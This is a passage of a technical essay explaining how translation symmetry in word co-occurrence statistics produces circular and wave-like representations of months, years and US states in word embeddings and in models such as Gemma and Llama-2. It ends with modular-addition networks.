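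For an open line, the first two components give a horseshoe. Suppose the years run from 1700 to 2020 and σ is 0.5, which is now 80 years. The second component is highest in the middle, at 1860, and lowest towards the ends. The first increases through most of the period but turns back at about 1750 and 1970, so the two tips of the horseshoe bend towards each other without meeting. Statisticians have long seen such horseshoes when reducing a table of similarities to a two-dimensional plot, and Fikioris lists this among the uses of the exponential matrix.

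Components 3, 4 and 5 are the higher harmonics of the same kernel, and they produce the ripples.

A similar curve appears when the items are character counts instead of words. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, and in the first three the counts lay along a curve resembling a helix.

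Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions, while a single dimension would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps them distinguishable. This fits the mathematics of waves. If the ideal table of similarities has a narrow peak at distance zero, building it from only a few waves widens the peak and adds smaller bumps on either side, which engineers call ringing. The proofs about word embeddings don't explain where this similarity table comes from, because characters are not vocabulary items with co-occurrence counts. The model has to calculate the count from the lengths of the tokens.

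### Reading a position from the waves

A linear probe on the character counts achieved an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance, although the counts lie on a strongly curved path. A probe can do this by adding up waves to imitate a straight line, and Proposition 4 of Karkada and colleagues limits how large the error can be. On a ring cut open at one point, the recipe is

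x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first sine captures 61 per cent of the variance in position, the first two 76 per cent, the first five 89 per cent and the first ten 94 per cent. The fit improves slowly because the position jumps from one end of the scale to the other at the cut, and smooth waves fit a jump poorly. The paper proves that, if slower waves always come first, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of components. For positions on a map, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√r.

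An open line has no such jump. With σ = 0.5, its first component alone captures about 92 per cent of the variance in position, and adding the third brings this to 98 per cent. The second component is symmetric about the midpoint, so it doesn't help to tell early years from late ones. A probe can therefore be very accurate with only a few components, so its accuracy doesn't show that a model stores the years along a straight line.

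### Waves across a map

The shift argument also applies to places, which have two coordinates. On a grid that wraps round in both directions, any shift is a combination of steps east and steps north. Each step multiplies the complex wave e^(i(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂)) by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector of every distance-only table on the grid. Its real part is a plane wave, a set of parallel stripes. The ratio of k₁ to k₂ gives the direction in which the stripes repeat, and the length of the vector (k₁, k₂) gives their spacing. As on the ring, the eigenvalue is the Fourier transform of the kernel at that frequency.

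If the kernel depends only on straight-line distance and the grid is square, a wave that completes one cycle from east to west is exactly as strong as a wave that completes one cycle from north to south. With a kernel that also favours slow waves, the first four components would contain two circles, one for each direction.

Real maps have edges, and places aren't arranged on a grid. Karkada and colleagues therefore found the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, using a table in which the entry for two states is 10·exp(−distance/20). Distance is measured in degrees between the states' centres, with a correction because a degree of longitude is shorter than a degree of latitude. They chose 10 and 20 by eye and report that the general pattern doesn't depend on them. The leading eigenvectors still varied slowly across the country, though they weren't perfect plane waves.

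The paper also calculated the shapes of square grids with open edges. The grids were distorted at the edges but not in the centre. On a grid of 31 × 31 points, a slice through the surface had the same horseshoe shape as a line of years.

### What the proofs assume

The propositions assume that the co-occurrence probability of two words equals the product of their individual probabilities, P_i P_j, times a function of their distance. The entries of M* then also depend only on distance. "May" can be far more frequent than "February" without violating this assumption, but it would fail if "May" and "June" co-occurred, relative to chance, much less than "June" and "July".

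Shift matrices require evenly spaced concepts because each shift must move every concept onto another. Moving every month forward by one does this, but moving every US state 300 kilometres east does not. With uneven spacing, the kernel still depends only on distance, but the sine waves are no longer exact. That is why the paper has formulas for months and years but only a numerical calculation for states.

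The proofs also require embeddings with enough dimensions to reproduce all of M*. With fewer dimensions, training discards eigenvectors of the table for the whole vocabulary, which differ from the waves of the 12 × 12 block. A discarded eigenvector may contain parts of several monthly waves along with patterns in thousands of other words. So even perfect symmetry among the months doesn't guarantee a circle in an embedding of ordinary size.

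Finally, the simplest version of the theory requires that M*, which covers the whole vocabulary, have no negative eigenvalues. In real text it has many, even though exponential kernels on their own have none. The formula for the ring gives only positive eigenvalues, and Fikioris confirms the same for the open-line matrix when ρ is between 0 and 1. Karkada and colleagues therefore use a weaker assumption. They split M* into a part built from its positive eigenvalues and a part built from its negative ones, and assume that each part depends only on distance among the months. The proof then works with a kernel that combines the two. This is still an additional assumption, because the split involves every word in the vocabulary, so even if the months' entries in M* depend only on distance, their entries in the two parts may not.

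## Does real text have this symmetry, and do trained models show the predicted shapes?

The proofs assume that M* and its positive and negative parts have translation symmetry, which can be tested on a large corpus. Karkada and colleagues used the November 2023 edition of English Wikipedia. They dropped articles with fewer than 200 words, which left 3.37 million articles, and kept the 25,000 most frequent words. These include the months, the years and the US states.

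### Months in Wikipedia

If the entries in the 12 × 12 table for the months depend only on distance, all entries on a line parallel to the diagonal are equal, so the table has stripes. The Wikipedia table has these stripes. Karkada and colleagues plotted the average entry at each distance, with bars showing how much individual months vary. An exponential kernel wrapped around the year fits the averages well at every distance except zero. The same symmetric pattern appeared in |M*| and in the positive and negative parts separately.

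At distance zero, the score is a month's score with itself, on the table's diagonal. How often "March" recurs within 16 words of another "March" probably depends more on how people build sentences than on the calendar, which would explain why this score departs from the curve. Because of this departure, the fitted curve alone puts the waves in the right order but gives slightly wrong proportions between the circles.

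Storan and colleagues measured the symmetry in text8, their 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry in the months' table with the average for its distance, and these averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.87). Some of the remaining 13 per cent may be sampling noise. Each month occurs about 3,000 times in text8, so a given pair would fall within 16 words of each other by chance only about 17 times. Karkada and colleagues' corpus is 160 times larger, so noise should matter much less there.

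If the symmetry were exact, the cosine and sine of each frequency would have the same eigenvalue. In text8, the eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59 for one cycle a year, and 0.88 and 0.76 for two cycles. A component's amplitude is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so the two one-cycle components place the months on an ellipse about 17 per cent longer than it is wide.

The components are nevertheless close to pure waves. Storan and colleagues measured the share of each component's squared length that belongs to its main frequency. It was 0.99 and 0.86 for the first pair and 0.92 and 0.88 for the second, compared with an average of about 0.17 for a random pattern. The first pair's average eigenvalue is 2.3 times the second's, below the limit of four for an exponential kernel.

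Both groups measured Wikipedia, so the second study isn't evidence that other kinds of writing have the same symmetry. Encyclopedia articles contain many dates and date ranges. The months might be related differently in gardening magazines or novels, which large language models also train on.

### The two meanings of "May"

A second meaning makes a word more frequent. This raises the co-occurrence expected by chance but may hardly change the actual co-occurrence. In text8, "may" occurs 19,115 times, mostly as a verb, and is about six times as frequent as the other months.

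Suppose one in six occurrences of "may" is the month, and the month appears near "June" five times as often as chance predicts, while the verb appears near "June" exactly as often as chance predicts. With both meanings counted together, "may" appears near "June" (5 + 5 × 1)/6 = 1.67 times as often as chance predicts, so the entry in M* is 0.50 instead of the 1.33 it would be for the month alone. Its associations with the other months weaken in the same way, and its point moves off the circle.

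Storan and colleagues dealt with this by keeping an occurrence of "may" only if the next two words were digits, the previous word was a digit, or an adjacent word was another month. This left 3,129 occurrences, similar to the counts for the other months, and raised the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions from 0.90 to 0.96. Selecting for month names next to "may" could exaggerate how often May appears near other months. But the rule treats the other eleven months alike, so it can't by itself place May between April and June.

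Karkada and colleagues left "May" in the corpus but excluded it when calculating the principal components of the word embeddings, so that one ambiguous word wouldn't tilt the axes. In Gemma 2 2B, May's activation stays distorted through all the layers when the prompt is only the name of the month. It recovers only with a prompt such as "The month of the year is May", and Karkada and colleagues list this recovery among the phenomena that still lack a theory.

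### Years and the world wars

The years from 1700 to 2020 are a stricter test of the symmetry. They form 51,360 pairs, and translation symmetry allows only 320 different values, one for each possible distance. Karkada and colleagues again found that the entries depend mainly on distance, and that an exponential kernel plus a constant fits them. The constant is needed because some entries in M* are negative, meaning that the years co-occur less often than chance predicts, and an exponential curve is never negative. It does not affect the predicted shape, because centring removes it.

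The symmetry is weakest around the two world wars. Wikipedia has a huge number of articles about them, so pairs of war years are related in a way that equally distant pairs of peacetime years are not. When Karkada and colleagues plotted the components of the year embeddings against each other, the curves were smooth for most of the period but had kinks at both wars. The curves kept their overall shape despite the kinks, and the shape changed little when they chose different first and last years.

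The symmetry requires the relation between years to weaken with distance at the same rate in every period. It can hold even if Wikipedia mentions 1990 more often than 1750. But if articles on the eighteenth century typically covered several decades in a paragraph and articles on the twentieth only a few years, the kernel would be wider for earlier years, and the waves would no longer have a constant wavelength.

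### What the match with word embeddings tests

Karkada and colleagues estimated the kernel's parameters from the corpus, used them in the formulas for rings and open lines to predict curves, and compared those curves with the principal components of the embeddings. The years are a stricter test, because on an open line the kernel's range σ determines the frequencies as well as the relative amplitudes. The predicted curves matched the embeddings in both frequency and relative amplitude.

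The overall size was usually wrong, because Karkada and colleagues fitted the kernel to M* rather than |M*|. They accepted this error because measuring the kernel on |M*| would have required computing the eigenvectors of the whole 25,000-word table.

They also treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, which gives 365 points on the ring instead of 12. With only 12 points, a wave of five or six cycles a year has barely two points per cycle, so it is hard to recognise. The 365 points made the curves of one component against another clearly visible, and these curves followed the formula for a ring.

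This agreement is less independent than it may seem. Karkada and colleagues calculated the embeddings from the eigenvectors of M*, without running word2vec. Storan and colleagues used only the 12 × 12 block for the months. If such a block has perfect stripes, algebra guarantees that its eigenvectors are waves, so the comparison can't show that a network would learn them. The comparison measures how much the imperfections of real text disturb the shape.

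For text8, the disturbance is small. Storan and colleagues took the average entry at each distance, calculated where each month should fall on the first two circles, and rotated the prediction for each plane to fit the actual embeddings. The cosine between a month's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16°. When they shuffled the names of the months 500 times, the average was 0.35, which is above zero because rotating each plane to the best fit produces some agreement even for a random order.

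So the embeddings test a claim about text that could have been false. Wikipedia's month table might have had no stripes, or its kernel might have made a fast wave the strongest. The evidence that training finds these eigenvectors comes from the word2vec experiments described earlier, and the claim needs separate evidence for larger models.

### Months and years in Gemma

Gemma 2 2B provides some of that evidence, because its activations come from a 26-layer network trained to predict text rather than from a co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues gave it the prompts "The month of the year is [month]" and "In the year [year]" and recorded the activation at the last token. They compared these activations with the same theoretical curves, using the parameters measured on Wikipedia. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve, as in the word embeddings.

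The comparison is mostly visual, and a circle is weak evidence on its own. Any model that gives neighbouring months similar vectors, including December and January, is likely to put the months on some kind of loop. Training could also have produced the circle because later layers use it for calendar arithmetic. The relative amplitudes of the waves are more informative, because the theory derives them from text. Storan and colleagues scored the agreement month by month for text8. A similar score for Gemma, with the amplitudes fixed in advance by the corpus, would be a stronger test than a plot. Changing the statistics of the training text and checking whether the shape changes as predicted would be stronger still, but Karkada and colleagues didn't retrain Gemma.

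Gemma's activations for years also have a pattern that the word embeddings lack. The word-embedding vocabulary treats "1835" as a single item, but Gemma reads it as four separate digits. As a result, years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations, which appear as bright lines parallel to the diagonal of the Gram matrix.

Karkada and colleagues attribute the lines to how Gemma splits up numbers, but the lines don't break translation symmetry. Two years share their last two digits exactly when the gap between them is a multiple of 100, and their last digit when it is a multiple of 10. The extra similarity therefore still depends only on distance, and it strengthens waves that repeat every 100 or 10 years. However, the exponential kernel doesn't account for the lines, and the statistics of whole words don't determine the entire shape.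 If Gemma grouped years by their first two digits, the symmetry would break, because 1799 and 1801 would be less similar than 1801 and 1803, even though both pairs are two years apart.

### The map of the United States

Karkada and colleagues ran the widest comparison of models on the 48 contiguous states. It covered word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter Google model that turns a whole text into a single vector. Both Gemma models received the prompt "The location of the US state …" with a state's name. The researchers coloured a map by each principal component and compared it with the map they had calculated from the distances between states. In all three models, the leading components varied slowly across the country, much as predicted.

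For Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues had to omit the strongest component. It separated states with two-token names, such as New York, West Virginia and North Dakota, from the rest, so it reflected spelling more than geography. The inner products between states also reflected other kinds of meaning, although the researchers judged that geography dominated.

The states support the theory less strongly than the months and years do. For the months and years, the researchers measured the kernel in the corpus and used it to make the predictions. For the states, they picked the kernel's parameters by eye. The prediction for the states is also less specific, because components that vary slowly across the map only require neighbouring states to have similar vectors. Suppose states in the South co-occurred twice as strongly as equally distant states in the West. Translation symmetry would fail badly,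 but the leading components could still vary slowly. So the maps agree with the theory, but they can't easily distinguish exact dependence on distance from a looser tendency for nearby states to co-occur.

### Recovering dates from the waves

A linear probe recovers a position by adding up waves, and it can give a weak wave a large weight, so without noise the amplitudes don't affect the result. The kernel matters only because it determines which waves are among the first r components. The remaining error is the part of the straight line that the missing, faster waves would have supplied.

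For a ring with many points, Proposition 4 of Karkada and colleagues limits the squared error, as a share of the variance in position, to

12 / (π²(r − 1)).

This is about 12 per cent for 11 components and 6 per cent for 21.

They tested the prediction on the word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others, varying the number of components it used. As they added components, the training error fell at roughly the predicted rate. At 60 components it dropped to almost nothing, because 60 adjustable weights can fit 60 years exactly. The error on the other years spiked at the same point, which is a sign of overfitting, and the spike disappeared when they penalised large weights. The theory therefore applies below 60 components.

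The proof covers a ring, but the years form an open line. For an exponential kernel on an open line, the formulas of Proposition 3 imply that the error falls as 1/r only while the waves are long compared with the kernel's range. Once the waves are shorter than that, the error should fall faster, eventually as 1/r³, because an open line has no jump for the waves to fit. The experiment shows that the slow waves come first and carry most of the information about the date, but it doesn't precisely test the rate for an open line.

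### Does this explain the maps inside Llama-2?

Karkada and colleagues proposed this mechanism partly to explain Gurnee and Tegmark's results from probing Llama-2, in an experiment much larger than the one on years. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model names of places and people, titles of artworks and newspaper headlines, and recorded the activation at the last token. They fitted linear probes with a penalty on large weights and tested them on held-out names. The table gives the R² of probes placed 60 per cent of the way through the network.

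| Dataset | Items | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

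Nonlinear networks with 256 hidden neurons did little better than the linear probes. For places worldwide, they raised the larger model's R² only from 0.911 to 0.926.

Some of the details fit the wave account. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the leading principal components, and the predictions needed far fewer components to rank items well than to give accurate values. Slow waves would produce this gap, because the first wave on an open line rises through most of the range. It therefore puts most items in roughly the right order, but exact values need the faster waves as well. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest instead that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe needs extra parameters to convert it into years or degrees.

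The theory doesn't account for other details. The first several components separated kinds of item, such as cities from natural landmarks, rather than positions. The exact formulas also require evenly spaced items that are single words in the vocabulary, but the places are spread unevenly and most of their names have several tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture a different structure, a mesh of reference points at several scales, in which the model represents a place as a combination of the nearest points. A linear probe could also recover positions from such a mesh.

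They also describe a simpler way for a probe to succeed. The model might record only which country a place is in, using a separate direction for each country. During training, the probe can learn a latitude and longitude for each direction, so it will put every French town at the centre of France. This could give a high R² even though the model has no map.

To test this possibility, Gurnee and Tegmark removed whole countries or centuries from the probe's training data. They defined an item's error as the share of other items that the probe placed closer to the item's true position than it placed the item itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, removing a country raised the error for places in that country from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually got the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. Removing a century raised the error for the historical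 figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The evidence for a continuous scale is therefore better for time than for space. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a hierarchy of regions or periods that cross the borders of countries and decades could still explain the results.

Word statistics can supply some of this information without a transformer. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word co-occurrence in 2009, and Louwerse and Benesh later found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated two of the Llama-2 experiments with ordinary word embeddings, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. On the same places and historical figures, R² reached 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death.

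The Llama-2 models do much better, but much of their advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Two towns with the same name have the same averaged vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors computed from individual Wikipedia articles, one for each place or person. On the items that had them, these vectors matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and Llama-2 7B on the year of death. They are also static, and were trained only on the words around links to an article and the links between articles.

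This supports one part of the explanation by Karkada and colleagues, that associations between words and entities contain enough information for a probe to recover approximate dates and places. But it doesn't show that the associations have translation symmetry, because a probe can succeed without that symmetry.

Barenholtz also found that the transformers' lead came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, all the representations ordered items poorly. A model that stored only countries and centuries would produce this pattern, but so would a set of waves without the fast ones. The historical figures span 3,000 years, so a wave with one cycle per century would be roughly the sixtieth component.

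## Why do the months still form a circle when they never appear together?

The explanation so far relies on the 12 × 12 block of M* that records how often the months co-occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle needs this block by erasing it. In their Wikipedia table, they set the co-occurrence probability of every pair of months to P_i P_j, the value expected by chance, which made all 144 entries of the block zero, including each month's score with itself. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for all 25,000 words in the vocabulary. They again left "May" out of the principal component analysis, and the other eleven months still lay on a circle in calendar order. The inner products of the months' embeddings also came close to the block's original entries, which the calculation no longer contained.

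The experiment removed only the links between months, which is milder than removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, as the paper describes it. A sentence such as "The ski season runs from December to March" no longer linked December with March, but it still linked both months with "ski". Each month kept its entries for the other 24,988 words.

### A season shared by many words

Karkada and colleagues propose that the circle comes from those other entries. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Neighbouring months therefore have similar associations with many other words, which is enough to give them similar vectors. On this account, the time of year is a latent variable that affects a large part of the vocabulary, and the months are only the most obvious examples.

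Their model makes this precise. Let t be the time of year that a passage is about, and T the length of the year. Each seasonal word i has a time t_i at which it is most common, and its probability varies around its average P_i:

P(i | t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)].

The function g is symmetric, peaks at zero and falls steadily towards the opposite time of year. Its average over the year is zero, so the season affects when a word occurs but not its total number of occurrences over the year.

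The model also assumes that, once the season is fixed, words occur independently of each other. The probability of seeing i and j together at time t is then P(i | t) P(j | t), and averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + average of g(t − t_i) + average of g(t − t_j) + average of g(t − t_i) g(t − t_j)].

The two middle averages are zero. The last one measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Because the year is a ring, moving both words forward by the same amount doesn't change the overlap. The overlap, and therefore the PMI and M*, depends only on the words' separation in the year, t_i − t_j. The eigenvectors are Fourier modes by the earlier argument about shifts on a ring, but now they extend over all the seasonal words.

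For example, let g be a cosine with height 0.8, so that a word is 1.8 times as common as average in its peak season and 0.2 times as common half a year later. The overlap is then 0.32 cos(2πd/T) for two words whose peaks are d apart. Words with the same peak co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, words with peaks three months apart co-occur as often as chance predicts, and words with opposite peaks co-occur 0.68 times as often. Two months co-occur more often than chance when they suit the same kind of passage, and they need no other reason to appear near each other.

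Taking the logarithm to get the PMI distorts this cosine slightly. In the example, it adds a wave with two cycles a year whose eigenvalue is negative and about a twelfth the size of the main one. Karkada and colleagues mention this as one way a perfectly symmetric latent variable can produce negative eigenvalues.

Translation symmetry is a consequence of the model, but it requires the seasonal words to have peaks spread evenly over the year and to share the same g. Real words clearly differ in how seasonal they are, but this matters little, at least for weak cosine profiles. If word i's profile has amplitude a_i, the overlap between words i and j becomes ½ a_i a_j cos(2πd/T). Placing each word at a distance a_i/√2 from the centre, in the direction of its season, reproduces this overlap. Weakly seasonal words then lie closer to the centre, and the months stay on a circle if they are about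 equally seasonal.

### Why 144 entries hardly matter

The eigenvalue of a wave is a sum with one term for each word. With N seasonal words evenly spaced around the year, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them therefore grow in proportion to N. But the deleted block has 144 entries however large the vocabulary is.

In the cosine example, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of about 0.16N, which is 160 for 1,000 seasonal words. The largest eigenvalue of the deleted block is 0.16 × 12 = 1.92. Weyl's inequality implies that deleting the block moves no eigenvalue by more than 1.92. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the rotation of the eigenvectors to roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue, here about 1.92/160, or 0.012 radians.

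This small rotation could in principle fall entirely on the twelve months, which make up a small part of an eigenvector with 1,000 entries. Their share of its length is √(12/1000), or about 0.11, so the months' pattern could change by up to 11 per cent. That bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows.

The protection is weaker for faster waves, which add finer detail to the basic circle. Their eigenvalues drop off quickly when g is smooth, so the gaps around them are smaller and a deletion can mix them with other patterns. The theorem also applies to a fixed number of dimensions and a vocabulary that grows without limit, whereas Wikipedia has a finite number of seasonal words, which Karkada and colleagues did not estimate. The proof therefore explains why a circle can survive, but we know that 25,000 words are enough only from the experiment.

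### Where the deletion goes

A small example shows what happens to the erased information. Take two months, January and July, and ten other words, five wintry and five summery. Let every entry in the table be 1 for words of the same season and −1 for words of opposite seasons. The table has a single pattern, winter against summer, with eigenvalue 12. Setting the four entries for January and July to zero changes the eigenvalues as follows:

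| Other seasonal words | Largest eigenvalue before deletion | Largest after | New negative eigenvalue | January's inner product with itself, from the largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 11.71 | −1.71 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 102 | 101.96 | −1.96 | 0.96 |

The original inner product was 1, so the winter–summer pattern restores 75 per cent of the deleted entry when there are ten other words and 96 per cent when there are a hundred. The entry is still missing from the full matrix because the new pattern with the negative eigenvalue, which mostly involves the two months, exactly cancels the restored value.

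An embedding with one dimension keeps the large pattern and drops the small one, so it places January and July on opposite sides, as it would with the unaltered table. A model with enough dimensions and separate vectors for central words and neighbours also learns the small pattern, so the product of January's central vector and July's neighbour vector is zero, matching the altered table. This is why Karkada and colleagues claim robustness for embeddings of intermediate size. They use 1,000 dimensions, 4 per cent of the number needed to guarantee an exact fit.

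However, the geometry is slightly more robust than the predictions. The Gram matrix of the central vectors follows |M*|, which adds the small pattern instead of subtracting it, so January and July end up further apart at full size, not on top of each other. In the simplest version of the theory, where inner products equal the entries of M*, a zero block would shrink every month to a vector of length zero. But that version requires M* to have no negative eigenvalues, and M* always has one if a word scores zero with itself but not with other words.

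### Testing with helper words

If the circle comes from the months' associations with seasonal words, a few of those words should be enough to rebuild it. Karkada and colleagues took a table of only 22 words, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and again set the associations between months to zero. The resulting embeddings put the months in the right order, this time with "May" included in the analysis. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Since there were more number words than seasonal ones, the difference lies in the words' associations with the months, which didn't vary with the season for the number words.

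To find seasonal words systematically, they measured how strongly each word's embedding related to each month's. They then multiplied each of the twelve values by its month's point on a circle, with the points spaced 30° apart, and added the results. A word equally related to every month scores zero because the points cancel, while a winter word gets a large total that points towards winter. The hundred words with the largest totals gave a very good reconstruction.

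They also varied the number of helpers, H, and measured the mismatch between the rebuilt and original shapes after aligning them as closely as possible. With helpers from the top hundred, the error fell as 1/√H, so four times as many helpers halved it. Averages of independent noisy measurements improve at the same rate. With randomly chosen words as helpers, the error fell more slowly and stayed higher.

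Selecting words this way is somewhat circular reasoning, because the scoring rule already includes the calendar order of the months. It picks out words whose associations with the months rise and fall once over the year. The test can therefore show that such words are enough to produce the circle, but not that they are its only source. The experiment with the full vocabulary doesn't have this problem, because nobody selected its words for being seasonal.

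### Analogies survive a similar deletion

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) had already found this kind of robustness in word analogies. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, they edited a web corpus of three billion words and retrained word2vec on it. To test capital cities, for instance, they deleted every sentence that contained both a country and its capital, such as "Portugal" and "Lisbon". In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list. Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so they ran further versions in which they replaced each deleted sentence with two sentences, each containing one of the words.

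The table gives the percentage of analogies that the embeddings completed correctly. The averages are for two standard sets of analogy questions, Google and BATS.

| Relation | Full text | Related pairs deleted | Any two listed words deleted | Any two deleted, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Country and nationality | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
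| Person and occupation | 45.1 | 41.8 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Average, Google | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Average, BATS | 18.3 | 16.2 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

The averages fell modestly, but some relations lost a lot. For people and their occupations, replacement sentences brought the score under the harsher deletion back from 12.0 to 34.9, so most of the loss came from the words becoming rarer. Capitals lost about a third of their accuracy even with replacements. After the deletion, the nearest words to the predicted capital of Spain were "Barcelona" and "Valencia", and "Madrid" came fifth. Other words were enough to place the prediction among Spanish cities, but picking out the capital apparently depended partly on sentences that named it with the country.

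For the months, the shared associations may supply more of what the embedding needs, because seasonal words vary with a month's position in the year. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Chiang and colleagues also lost everything else in the sentences they deleted, whereas Karkada and colleagues changed only the table. Deleting every Wikipedia sentence that names two months would match Chiang and colleagues' experiment more closely, and it would also remove some of the evidence linking months to seasonal words.

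*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) explains the analogy result with the same comparison of sizes. In its model, each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and the vocabulary contains all 2^d combinations. The attributes affect co-occurrence independently, and each one produces an eigenvector of the PMI table with an eigenvalue of order 2^d. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen", removes one entry from each word's row. The paper bounds the effect by about √(2^d). With twelve attributes, the bound is about 64, while the eigenvalues are of order 4,096. "King" and "queen" still differ in how they co-occur with every other masculine and feminine word, so the gender direction hardly changes.

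They confirmed this in simulations and in a Wikipedia table with 10,000 words, where erasing the entries for related pairs barely reduced accuracy. In both cases, analogies failed at high embedding dimensions because the deletion had added noisy eigenvectors that a smaller embedding would have left out. Random errors in the table have a similar effect. This is another reason to expect clearer shapes at moderate dimensions. Karkada and colleagues report that their low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the geography of the US states more faithfully.

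### Seasons alongside other attributes

A vocabulary that varied only with the season would be very unrealistic. Karkada and colleagues therefore combined the two models, giving every word both a time of year and a set of binary attributes. Season and attributes multiply the co-occurrence probability separately, so in the PMI, which is a logarithm, their effects add:

PMI = (seasonal part) + (attribute part) + constant.

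The seasonal part is the same for all attributes, and the attribute part is the same for all seasons, so the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, apart from the constant one, are of two types. Some are waves round the year that don't depend on the attributes, and the others separate words by one attribute regardless of season. With N times of year and 2^d combinations of attributes, both types have eigenvalues proportional to the vocabulary size, N·2^d, so adding attributes doesn't weaken the protection against small deletions.

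Twelve words that share all their attributes and differ only in season have identical coordinates in the attribute directions. Subtracting their average removes these coordinates and leaves the circle. The seasonal waves would mix with the attributes if season and attributes weren't independent, for example if most winter words were about sport. An embedding with few dimensions could also use them all for strong attributes and leave out the waves.

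### The missing test in transformers

All these deletions involved word embeddings, and Chiang and colleagues left contextual language models to future work. Gemma's circle of months could therefore come from direct links between months, from seasonal words, or from both.

The latent variable model predicts that a transformer trained without any passage naming two months would still form the circle, if it learns from the same pairwise statistics. But a transformer can also use word order and longer combinations of words. It might learn the calendar from phrases such as "the month after March", which have nothing to do with the weather. In that case, a deletion that left the word embeddings almost unchanged could affect the transformer more. Retraining a model on altered text would settle this, as researchers have already done to study number tokens. A stronger test would also weaken the links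 between seasonal words and the months, which the theory predicts would make the circle deteriorate.

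## What do networks trained on modular addition learn?

The circle of months comes from counts of which words appear together, but such counts don't help a network learn modular addition. In the complete table of sums for a given p, every number a appears exactly once with every number b and exactly once with every answer c, so no pair is more common than chance predicts. The rule can be learned only from all three numbers together. Networks trained on such tables still learn waves, and researchers have worked out in detail how the networks use them.

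### Filling in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic modulo 97. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, so it can't distinguish multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo a prime p from addition modulo p − 1. The two tables are the same apart from the names of the symbols.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the other half right. This was the first report of grokking. With more training data, the gap between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in held-out accuracy was shorter.

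They also saw an early sign of waves. They plotted the output weights for modular addition with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. In one network, lines joining each number to the number 8 higher formed a loop. A wave with 12 cycles over the 97 numbers would produce this pattern. Such a wave places the numbers around a circle, and since 8 × 12 = 96, adding 8 moves a number 96/97 of a lap, which leaves it next to where it started.

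### How waves can add

For a frequency k, the embedding turns a into the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Adding the numbers then means adding two angles, which the standard trigonometric formulas do with products:

cos(2πk(a+b)/p) = cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

sin(2πk(a+b)/p) = sin(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) + cos(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p).

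The network never has to work out a remainder, because the waves repeat every p steps. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) = cos(2πk(a+b)/p) cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a+b)/p) sin(2πkc/p).

The waves in c are fixed numbers that the network can store as output weights, so this last step is a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

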